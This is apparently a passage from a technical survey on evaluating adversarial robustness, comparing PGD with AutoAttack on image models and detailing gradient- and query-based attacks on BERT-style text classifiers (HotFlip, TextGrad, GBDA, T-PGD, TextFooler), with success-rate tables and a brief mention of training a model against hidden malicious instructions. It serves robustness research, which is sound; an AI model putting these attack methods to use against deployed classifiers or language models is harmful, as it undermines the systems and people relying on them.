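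Researchers now often report results for both PGD and AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) does so for four ImageNet models, using 100 PGD steps. The gap between the two attacks varies with the models. Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD on ImageNet typically came within one point of RobustBench's figures. For the CIFAR-10 training methods in the earlier table from Pan and Yao, 50-step PGD overstated accuracy by 3.7 to 6.0 points. Their training recipe uses a lot of label smoothing, which may explain part of this larger gap.

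A gap of that size can change which method looks best. The single-step training method LIET scores higher than Pan's method under 50-step PGD (56.0% to 54.6%) but lower under AutoAttack (50.0% to 50.5%). PGD can still show that a model is weak, or that one model is far more robust than another, but a lead of one or two points under PGD is little evidence of greater robustness.

### Cheaper tests

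AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for shortcuts. An image that withstands every attack goes through 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack, whereas FGSM computes one gradient.

The simplest way to make AutoAttack faster is to run less of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and uses a fixed quarter of the test images (2,500) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. At an accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of just under one point, although comparisons between models are more precise because every model is tested on the same images. Omitting FAB and Square Attack often makes little difference to the measured accuracy. On the networks that Pan trained with the proposed method, adding them to the two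 versions of Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points. But the MNIST results show why an evaluator shouldn't omit them when testing an unfamiliar defence.

Sriramanan and colleagues designed an attack that adds a term to the margin loss to reward moving the predicted probabilities away from their original values. The term's weight falls to zero as the attack proceeds. The term smooths the loss at the start, when PGD is most likely to move toward the wrong class, so the attack needs fewer restarts.

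*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* proposes an attack, CR, as an alternative to AutoAttack that needs less computation. In the CIFAR-10 results that Pan compiles, robust accuracy under the two attacks differs by at most 0.2 points for 21 of 22 training methods. For the other method, it is 39.8% under CR and 32.5% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure has a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, so at least one network had probably suffered catastrophic overfitting. If so, CR is least reliable on models with masked gradients, where an accurate test matters most.

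*Auto-ART* (2026) instead screens models before the full evaluation, with a median speed-up of about 30 times. Its quick score, RDI, had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack on ten leading CIFAR-10 models, so the two scores ranked about 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. A separate check detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 known cases, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

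### Where FGSM is still useful

FGSM is a good first test of the evaluation code. On an ordinary image classifier, FGSM with a moderate ε should cause many errors. If it causes none, the evaluator may have passed the wrong labels, confused the pixel scales, or cut off the gradient.

Evaluators can also use FGSM to reject models quickly. A model that does badly under FGSM has already failed, so only the models that do well need to be tested with longer attacks. Some researchers also use FGSM to compare ordinary models. Hesse and colleagues combined it with PGD because AutoAttack reduced nearly all their ordinary ImageNet models to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. Running AutoAttack at a smaller ε would also have separated the models, without relying on a weak attack.

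The strongest case for single-step attacks is in training, where the attack runs on every batch. Plain FGSM training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, but improved versions now rival PGD training. Pan's method takes a random step before its single gradient step. It reaches 27.15% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with averaged weights, and trains in about one hour instead of two. One of Pan's runs still collapsed on the test images, even though accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images used for monitoring. Even a trainer who monitors with PGD should therefore run AutoAttack on the finished model.

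## Text attacked through word embeddings

FGSM and PGD need an input that can change by a small amount, such as the brightness of a pixel. Words can't change this way, so researchers who use these attacks on text classifiers usually change the vectors that represent the words.

### From words to vectors

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, so a small change to one doesn't produce a slightly different word. If "good" is number 2,204, number 2,205 might be "harbour". The model uses the number to pick one column of a learned table, the embedding matrix, and passes that column to the rest of the network.

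*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) writes this lookup as the matrix multiplication $X = WH$, where $X$ contains the embeddings and $W$ is the embedding matrix. Each column of $H$ represents one token, with a 1 in that token's row and 0 everywhere else. The smallest possible change to $H$ is to swap one whole column for another, which replaces a token. After the lookup, however, the network works with real numbers, so backpropagation can compute $\nabla_X L$, which has one entry for each number in $X$.

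Suppose each word's embedding has only two numbers, with "good" at (1, 0.5), "decent" at (0.8, 0.9) and "bad" at (−0.9, 0.6). If the loss gradient at "good" is (−3, 4), FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the embedding to (0.9, 0.6). No word has that embedding, so the attacked input exists only inside the model, and turning it back into a word requires a separate step.

### The two attacks and their budgets

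When the embeddings are the input, FGSM keeps its usual form, $X + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_X L)$. Most work on text uses the L2 version, FGM, which moves along the gradient rather than its sign. In the example, FGM moves "good" to (0.94, 0.58). FGSM changes every token by the same amount, including words such as "the" that may hardly affect the answer, while FGM makes the largest changes to the tokens with the largest gradients.

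The iterative version repeats the L2 step and projects the total change back into the ball. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write it as

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F \le \varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert_F}\right)$$

Here $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient at the current point, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the L2 length of all the embeddings joined into one long vector. Embeddings have no valid range as pixels do, so the attack does not clip them.

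This budget covers the whole text, so an attacker can spread it over every word or use it all on one. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) instead gives each token its own L2 limit of ε. A text of $n$ tokens can move a total distance of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, which is about 15ε for a film review of 239 words. At equal ε, the per-token budget permits everything that the whole-text budget does and much more.

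The size of ε also means little without the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding in the example by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 doesn't change the model's answers, but "good" and "decent" are then 4.5 apart instead of 0.45, and a step of 0.1 has a tenth of its former effect. Training could therefore produce very large embeddings, which would make the attack harmless without making the model any more robust.

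Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, prevent this by normalising the embeddings:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

The mean and variance weight each word by its frequency in the training data. After normalisation, the embeddings of a 239-word review, with 256 numbers per word, have a total length of roughly 247. The budget of 5 that Miyato and colleagues used as a common point of comparison is about 2% of that. Zhu and colleagues don't normalise, but in one test they set ε to 1% of the length of $X$, which also adjusts for scale.

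Many papers do neither, so their values of ε aren't comparable. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) uses sign steps of 0.1 to train a detector of Bengali hate speech, while *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses L2 steps of 0.01. In a text of 100 tokens with 768 numbers each, changing every number by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 27.7. If the 0.01 applies to the whole text, that distance is nearly 2,800 times as large, although 0.1 is only ten times 0.01.

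### From one step to several

Miyato and colleagues introduced embedding attacks as a way to train better classifiers. They added a one-step L2 perturbation to the embeddings of an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and trained it to classify both the original and the perturbed text correctly. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, this reduced the error rate on unmodified reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%. Training with random noise, which hardly raises the loss, reduced it only to 7.20%.

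Adversarial training also changed the embeddings. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so a language model tends to place them close together. Before the training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", ahead of "excellent", and afterwards it was the nineteenth.

A follow-up, *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), restricted the perturbations to directions towards real words. The error rate was almost the same, 6.08% compared with 6.12% for its own version of the original method, so the benefit for clean accuracy doesn't seem to depend on whether the perturbations resemble word changes.

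FreeLB, a method from Zhu and colleagues, uses several attack steps. Ordinary PGD training computes a gradient at each step but updates the model's weights using only the final perturbed input. FreeLB also collects the gradient with respect to the weights at every step, with almost no extra computation, and updates the weights once using the average. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the average score of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, from 78.3 to 79.4. Results varied by task. In one set of runs with a larger model, accuracy on a small inference task was 86.7% with ordinary training, 87.4% with PGD and 89.2% with FreeLB, but on a paraphrase task both adversarial methods scored half a point below ordinary training.

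*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses FreeLB as a baseline, with three steps and budgets from 0.15 to 0.6.

### Better accuracy is not a robustness result

These experiments use the attack during training and measure accuracy on ordinary text. Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", since no word corresponds to the perturbed embedding and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. To measure robustness, an evaluator has to attack the trained model and count its errors.

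Papers on text often name FGSM or PGD without making clear whether they use it for training or as a test. *Gradient Masters* chose FGSM because it halved training time compared with PGD, which is not evidence of its strength as a test. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) uses FGSM as a test but doesn't compare it with a multi-step attack. The names can also be misleading. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) calls its training method PGD, although the method takes only one gradient step from a random start.

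Embedding-based training can also fail in ways that clean accuracy reveals. In *Where to Defend?* (2026), Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers against PGD attacks on the classifiers' internal vectors. Three of the four defences produced models that gave every sentence the same answer. No attack can change such a model's answer, so its attack success rate is zero, but it is right only about half the time. One-step training can also be unstable. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), a BERT toxicity classifier trained with FGM fell from 42.7% to 10.9% between its third and fourth epochs. This looks like the catastrophic overfitting of image models, though the paper attributes it to a few attention heads that dominate the gradient.

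### One step against several on the same model

Few researchers have published accuracy figures for one-step and multi-step embedding attacks on the same text classifier at the same budget. The closest recent comparison, by Slim and colleagues, used a model that compresses a sentence, sends it over a noisy channel and reconstructs it. They attacked its embeddings with FGSM, three-step PGD and FGM, and scored the output with BLEU, a measure of word overlap between 0 and 1. FGSM and PGD sharply reduced the undefended model's score, but the paper shows the results only as curves, so the gap between the attacks is hard to judge.

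Although all three attacks used ε = 0.3, FGM had a much smaller budget than FGSM and PGD. A sentence in this model has 40 positions with 128 numbers each. FGSM changes all 5,120 numbers by 0.3, which moves the sentence an L2 distance of 21.5, about 72 times as far as FGM moves it. FGSM and PGD had the same L∞ budget, and PGD's three steps of 0.1 were just enough to reach its limit.

In a later experiment, Slim and colleagues kept ε at 0.3 but used PGD steps of 1.0, which were so large that the attack could only move between corners of the ε-ball. BLEU was about 0.71 when they attacked the embeddings and about 0.10 when they attacked the vectors three layers later, so the effect of a given ε also depends on which vectors the attacker changes.

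The closest evidence from an actual classifier is in Yang, Liu and He's *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They computed one-step and multi-step perturbations for 1,000 IMDB reviews, using a normally trained BERT and one trained with a multi-step attack. The two perturbations had the same sign on more than 90% of the embedding dimensions, and agreed most on the adversarially trained model. They conclude that the extra steps are redundant for training.

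The 90% agreement doesn't show whether FGSM and PGD are redundant for testing. If all entries were the same size, it would correspond to a cosine of 0.8, about the same as the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions in Pan's image network before its robustness collapsed. Yang and colleagues also compared only directions, not accuracy under the two attacks.

Zhu and colleagues found another sign that the loss is well behaved near ordinary text. With ε at 1% of the length of the embeddings, PGD reached almost the same loss from each of 100 random starting points. They didn't run a one-step attack. The budgets in their main comparison were so small that the loss on an ordinarily trained model for the inference task typically rose by about 0.0005, which is rarely enough to change an answer. These results make it plausible that one step is nearly as strong as many at small embedding budgets,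 but they don't cover larger budgets.

### What an embedding-space score measures

Zhu and colleagues call an attacker who can change embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who can only edit text, because the first can make changes that no choice of words would produce. If so, surviving the embedding attack would be a demanding test. Part of this argument is valid. *The King is Naked* (2021) states that a model robust to every change within a region of embedding space is also robust to every word substitution inside that region. The converse is generally false. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) points out that a model can fail on vectors that match no word and still classify every real substitution correctly.

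But surviving PGD doesn't prove that a model is robust throughout the region, and robustness there covers only the substitutions that the region contains. In the two-number example, a ball of radius 0.3 around "good" contains no other word, so a model that is robust throughout it may still fail when someone writes "decent". A radius of 0.5 takes in "decent" along with countless points that aren't words, and a radius of 2 takes in "bad", which should change the model's answer. Real embeddings can be less orderly. In the LSTM of Miyato and colleagues before adversarial training, "bad" was closer to "good" than "excellent" was (by cosine distance), so a similarity limit loose enough to allow "excellent" would also have allowed "bad". For this reason, *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) replaces the ball with the smallest convex region that contains a word's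 synonyms.

Some attackers could change the vectors directly. Slim and colleagues describe one who has compromised the software between two stages of a transmission system. But with most text classifiers, the attacker can only supply text, so a robustness score measured in embedding space is useful mainly if it predicts how the classifier responds when the words change.

### Does it predict robustness to real edits?

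In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) compared word replacements with changes to embeddings. They replaced up to 30 words in IMDB reviews and up to 15 in news articles, either at random or with TextFooler, an attack that substitutes similar words. For each edited text, they used 15-step PGD to find the smallest L2 radius at which an embedding attack shifted BERT's output about as much as the edit did. They found a matching radius for 75% to 92% of the texts, depending on the dataset, the type of edit and the model. The radius tended to grow with the number of replaced words, with Kendall rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.52. They caution that two changes with a similar effect are not necessarily equivalent.

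They also repeated the test on models trained with FreeLB, which resisted both embedding attacks and word changes better. The matching radius grew on these models, though it would have stayed about the same if the training had helped equally against both. For random word changes in news articles, 3% of the matches on ordinary BERT needed a radius above 0.3, compared with 47% on the FreeLB model. This suggests that FreeLB improved resistance to embedding attacks more than resistance to word changes, so an embedding-space test would exaggerate its benefit.

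Tamber and colleagues more recently tested retrievers and rerankers, which score texts for relevance to a search query, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. They trained each type with several methods and counted the edits needed to make a bad text outscore a good one. The table shows the average number of edits under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens.

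| Model | No adversarial training | Trained on embedding changes | Trained on simple edits | Trained on HotFlip swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 16.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.4 |
| Reranker | 61.8 | 76.2 | 106 | 178 |
| Reward model | 93.8 | 123 | 176 | 258 |

Training on embeddings helped in all three cases, but less than training on real edits, even crude ones such as swapped letters and deleted words. Across all the word and character attacks, robustness correlated positively with the ε used in training, with coefficients from 0.17 to 0.75. The benefit was unreliable when the attacker inserted whole sentences. Inserted sentences add tokens, so they fall outside a ball around the existing embeddings.

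Results for BERT classifiers vary widely with the training recipe. In *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), PGD training on embeddings raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 19.1% to 24.8% on a news dataset. A version of FreeLB with more steps and a larger search region did much better. Yang and colleagues report far larger gains from one-step training:

| Training | IMDB | News topics | Question answering |
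|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| Five steps, 10 epochs | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| One step, random start, 30 epochs | 67.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| One step, start based on previous epoch, 30 epochs | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

All figures are accuracies under TextFooler. The one-step models trained for three times as many epochs, so the number of gradient computations was equal. The table therefore shows how well each recipe uses a fixed amount of computation, not that one-step perturbations are better. Yang and colleagues took the first two rows from an earlier paper.

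Researchers also use embedding attacks to train large language models, because searching for harmful text during training is very slow. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which this training considerably improved robustness to text attacks with orders of magnitude less computation. Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason. For simplified transformers that solve regression problems, they prove an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original inputs, and this bound falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings.

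*SecPO* (2026) reports a less favourable result for an eight-billion-parameter model trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the text it processes. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on a fixed set of text examples, and 2.2% to 7.0% of the time in six versions that added embedding attacks. The results are compatible if training with embedding attacks is better than no adversarial training but adds little to good text examples.

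Most of this evidence concerns the effects of training with embedding attacks. None of these experiments checked whether the attacks also work as a test, which would require measuring many classifiers under both embedding PGD and word attacks, then comparing the two rankings. An evaluator can still use embedding PGD to look for changes in sensitivity between versions of one model, provided the embeddings keep the same scale, but would need to test the model on edited text before claiming it is robust to such edits.

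## Text attacked by changing words and characters

Attackers who can only submit text can still use a gradient to choose which text to try next, but they can't reach that text through a series of ever smaller steps.

### What replaces the ε-ball

Limiting the number of edits isn't enough to keep a text's correct label the same. As Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out, inserting the single word "not" can reverse what a sentence means. Attacks on text therefore combine several limits, which Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort into four kinds. They illustrate them with Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day:

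- **Meaning.** Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this limit with one word.
- **Grammar.** "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning but introduces an error.
- **Overlap.** A version full of misspellings may still be readable, but too many characters differ from the original.
- **Suspicion.** "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and means the same, but a reader would guess that someone had altered it.

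Attacks on words usually enforce the first limit with a list of permitted replacements, which differs from attack to attack. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses several standard attacks that draw on a thesaurus, a database of word meanings, or embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. *S-GBT* (2026) allows the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5 in a common set of embeddings, while *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) allows the ten nearest within the same distance.

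Such a list makes the permitted set finite. A 20-word sentence with 50 replacements for each word has 1,000 variants that differ in one word, so an evaluator can try them all to find the exact worst case. If the attacker may change up to five words, there are about 4.9 trillion variants, and the evaluator needs a search method.

*S-GBT* reports "accuracy under attack" only for texts that the model classifies correctly without an attack, so its figures are higher than robust accuracy over the whole test set would be.

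### HotFlip, the counterpart of a single gradient step

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use one gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a word's embedding, $e_a$ the embedding of the present word and $e_b$ that of a candidate, the score of the swap is

$$g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

HotFlip uses the same linear approximation as FGSM, but to choose the best word in a vocabulary rather than the best point in a ball. *HotFlip* writes the score using the gradient with respect to the one-hot input, a column of zeros with a single 1 that selects a token. This is equal to the score written with the embedding gradient, because the embedding is a linear function of that column. *OutFlip* (2021) gives the word-level version, which picks the highest-scoring swap among words that are similar enough and have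 the same part of speech.

Suppose the gradient is (0.8, −0.5), the current word's embedding is (0.1, 0.2), and two candidate replacements have embeddings (0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.6). The first swap moves the embedding by (0.4, −0.1) and scores 0.32 + 0.05 = 0.37. The second moves it by (0.8, −0.8) and scores 0.64 + 0.40 = 1.04, so HotFlip picks the second.

That choice may be wrong, because the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance, and the second candidate is 1.13 away from the current word while the first is only 0.41 away. If the loss has a second derivative of −1.5 along both moves, it actually rises by 0.24 for the first candidate and by only 0.08 for the second. An FGSM attacker can shrink ε until the approximation is good, but the vocabulary fixes the distances in HotFlip, so a HotFlip attacker has to either accept the error or run a forward pass on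 each of the leading candidates to check them.

HotFlip's advantage is speed. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 100 has 19,800 possible single-character replacements. Testing them all takes 19,800 forward passes, while HotFlip ranks them after one forward and one backward pass.

### Why small steps disappear

One could instead run FGSM or PGD on the embeddings and then replace each changed vector with the nearest word. Suppose a small step moves the embedding of the word in the example from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.15). That point is 0.16 from the original word and 0.25 from the candidate at (0.5, 0.1). The original word is still the nearest, so decoding returns the unmodified text, even if the model misclassified the perturbed vector.

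Rounding after every step makes this worse, because the next step would again start from (0.1, 0.2), follow the same gradient and round back to the same word. If the attack keeps the unrounded vector, a second step of the same size reaches (0.4, 0.1), which is only 0.1 from the candidate, and the word changes. A very large first step would also change the word, but the linear approximation may have chosen a poor direction for it. The loss at the final word can also differ from the loss at the vector that was rounded to it.

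An attack can avoid this problem by moving only between real words, by keeping a continuous vector and decoding it into words from time to time, or by optimising the probability of each replacement and drawing words at random according to those probabilities.

### Repeated flips

Each step of HotFlip turns one real text into another. To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues apply a flip, recompute the gradient on the new text and choose the next flip, much as PGD recomputes its gradient after every step. They use beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts at each stage instead of just one. The attack needs no projection, because it stops when it reaches its limit on edits.

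Other discrete attacks have something like a projection. *SEP-Attack* (2026) replaces words in order of importance until the text exceeds the allowed distance from the original, then restores the least important original words.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters, but could not turn one known word into another. Changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" made the network reclassify an article about a South African township from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step, produced errors with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. Greedy search, which keeps only one, did worse, especially when the attacker needed a confident error. When any wrong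 answer with at least 50% confidence counted as a success, the attack changed 4.2% of the characters on average.

They also trained the network on flips, taking all the flips for a text from a single backward pass to save time. They still tested it with beam search, which recomputes gradients, so the setup resembles training with FGSM and testing with PGD. Beam search succeeded on 98.2% of texts against the ordinary network and on 69.3% against the trained one. Its success rate was 87.4% after training on perturbed embeddings, in the manner of Miyato and colleagues, and 95.6% after training on random character changes. Single-pass training therefore gave some real robustness and didn't collapse as FGSM training can on images, but beam search still fooled the trained network most of the time.

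### Choosing words by probability: TextGrad

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies PGD to the choice of edits in a text. It gives each word $i$ a probability $z_i$ of being replaced, and each candidate replacement $j$ for that word a probability $u_{ij}$.

1. A masked language model, which predicts words from their context, proposes replacements for each word.
2. The attack draws 20 texts at random according to the current probabilities.
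3. It computes the gradient of the loss on each of these texts and averages the results.
4. It takes a gradient step on $z$ and $u$. The loss includes a term for fluency, and its other part is a margin loss that becomes zero once the attack succeeds.
5. It projects the probabilities back, so that each $u_i$ sums to 1 and the $z_i$ sum to at most $k$, the number of permitted edits.
6. After 20 such steps, it draws 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the model. If none does, it restarts, up to ten times.

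The projection subtracts the same amount from every $z_i$ and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose $k = 1$ and a step leaves three words with the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6. Subtracting 0.25 gives 0.65, 0.35 and, after clipping, 0. These add up to 1, so the attack changes one word on average. But it samples independently whether to change each word, so both of the first two words change in about 23% of samples, and an implementation with a strict limit has to discard those.

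Because the attack evaluates the model only on real texts, small steps aren't lost to rounding. A step that raises a replacement's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the word appear twice as often in the sampled texts. On a BERT classifier for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, TextGrad succeeded on 93.5% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. The rate fell to 90.3% without restarts and to 78.3% without restarts or random sampling.

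### A distribution over the whole vocabulary: GBDA

The gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) of Guo and colleagues also optimises probabilities, but it gives every token in the vocabulary a chance at every position. The attack stores a score $\Theta_{ij}$ for token $j$ at position $i$ and turns the scores into random weights:

$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + n_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + n_{iv})/T\big)}$$

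Here $n_{ij}$ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one token. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, so the loss has a gradient with respect to $\Theta$.

In the two-number example, a weight of 62.5% on the original word and 37.5% on the first candidate gives the vector (0.25, 0.16). Nearest-word decoding would always turn this vector back into the original word. GBDA samples tokens instead, so a candidate with a final probability of 37.5% appears in more than a third of the samples. The attack draws up to 100 texts, and in 100 draws a word with a probability of only 3% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Sampling is less reliable when several unlikely words have to appear together.

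GBDA has no fixed limit on edits, but its loss penalises unlikely text and changes in meaning. With 100 optimisation steps, the attack cut the accuracy of BERT classifiers from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB film reviews.

An attack that chooses tokens can produce text that the model then splits into different tokens. GBDA may choose "jui" and "cy", but the model splits the finished word "juicy" into "juic" and "y". This happens to about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues report accuracy after splitting the text again. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) uses the same kind of random weights to search for misspellings, with limits on length and on how different the word looks.

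### Decoding with a language model: T-PGD

Textual PGD (T-PGD), from *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), stays closest to PGD on images. It adds a small random perturbation to the embeddings, then takes L2 gradient steps. After each step, it passes the perturbed embeddings through several BERT layers and decodes the result into text with BERT's word-prediction layer. If the text is new and more similar to the original than earlier attempts, the attack tries it on the target model. If the target still classifies it correctly, the search continues from the perturbed embeddings rather than the decoded text, so small steps can add up until a word changes.

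T-PGD computes gradients on the attacker's own BERT model and takes only answers from the target model, so it is a transfer attack with some feedback. On SST-2, it succeeded on 97.0% of 1,000 sentences that a BERT target had classified correctly.

Replacing the gradient steps with random noise of the same mean and variance lowered the success rate to 47.5%. The gradient clearly helps, but random perturbations and a decoder that rewrites text still succeeded on nearly half the sentences. The loss also contains a term that rewards reproducing the original sentence. Removing that term raised the success rate to 100%, but the average similarity to the original fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and the texts contained more grammatical errors.

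### Attacks that only query the model

The most widely used attacks on text classifiers need no gradients. TextFooler, introduced by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. It ranks words by importance by deleting each in turn and measuring how much the confidence in the correct class falls. Starting with the most important word, it takes up to 50 close synonyms and discards any that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to a separate similarity model. If any of the remaining words fool the classifier, it uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it uses the one that most lowers confidence in the correct class and moves on to the next word.

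These are its results against BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Average words per text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake-news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

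*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) notes that a search of this kind queries the model once for every word before it changes anything. This is partly why long texts need many queries. An attacker with access to gradients could rank all the words after a single backward pass.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces the synonym list with context-aware suggestions from a masked language model. In figures compiled by Guo and colleagues, it leaves 10.6% accuracy on news topics after 213 queries and 11.4% on IMDB after 454, somewhat better than TextFooler on both datasets. GBDA, which optimises its texts on GPT-2 and then tries them on BERT, leaves 8.8% on news topics after 107 queries and 8.5% on IMDB after 116.

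Query counts favour attacks that do most of their work elsewhere, though. GBDA's 107 queries leave out the 100 optimisation steps on GPT-2, each with ten sampled inputs. Yuan and colleagues compared attacks on XLNet, another pretrained language model, using SST-2:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries to the target | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 89.2% | 97 | 20.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 97.3% | 67 | 23.8% |
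| GBDA, by transfer | 56.6% | 103 | 45.0% |
| T-PGD | 97.3% | 211 | 14.8% |

T-PGD matched BERT-Attack's success rate with fewer changed words and no access to confidence scores, but it needed three times as many queries, plus its own gradient computations. GBDA did much worse here than in the tests by Guo and colleagues, who reported better transfer on other datasets.

### Whether more gradient steps help

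Hou and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of permitted edits. On a BERT classifier, TextGrad's success rate rose with the number of steps on all five datasets, and five steps were enough to beat the best query-based attack on each. Each TextGrad step averages 20 gradients, so five steps take far more computation than five steps of PGD on an image, and the usual 20 steps need 400 gradients for each start. TextGrad took 3.7 seconds per text on average, compared with 1.0 for TextFooler and 1.7 for BERT-Attack.

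The next table gives success rates on SST-2 by the share of words the attack may change. "Greedy" searches by trying replacements on the classifier, without using gradients. The same kind of language model proposes the candidate replacements for HotFlip, Greedy and TextGrad.

| Attack | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 9.3% | 27.5% | 39.8% | 56.1% | 60.0% |
| TextFooler | 14.6% | 42.7% | 62.8% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
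| BERT-Attack | 19.4% | 44.0% | 72.4% | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Greedy | 18.0% | 49.2% | 68.5% | 87.8% | 90.1% |
| TextGrad | 31.6% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 93.5% | 95.8% |

At a limit of 25%, TextGrad leads HotFlip by 37 points. The gap is larger on two other pretrained models, RoBERTa (96.5% to 23.3%) and ALBERT (93.5% to 18.4%). Some of the gap must come from TextGrad's restarts and random samples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of taking many steps instead of one.

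Greedy search beats HotFlip by almost 32 points without using gradients. When the candidate list is short, trying each replacement works much better than estimating its effect with a linear approximation, as one would expect if most replacements are far from the original word. On images, gradient-based estimates usually work better because there are too many possible changes to try. HotFlip's main advantage is that it ranks a whole vocabulary in one pass, which helps little when the attacker can choose from only 50 words.

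The limit on how many words an attack may change affects its success rate as much as the choice of method. BERT-Attack with a 30% limit does nearly as well as TextGrad with a 25% limit, and TextFooler's success rate almost doubles between 10% and 25%. SST-2 sentences average about 17 words, so the 5% limit allows roughly one edit, and the exact worst case would be easy to compute.

Gradients can also help an attack choose which words to replace. *WADBERT* (2026) tested a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests against five attacks, and the detector kept between 63% and 84% accuracy. The most successful attack was A2T-MLM, which uses gradients only to choose the words and a language model to replace them. TextFooler was the least successful. This is modest evidence for using gradients to choose words, since the attacks also chose their replacements differently.

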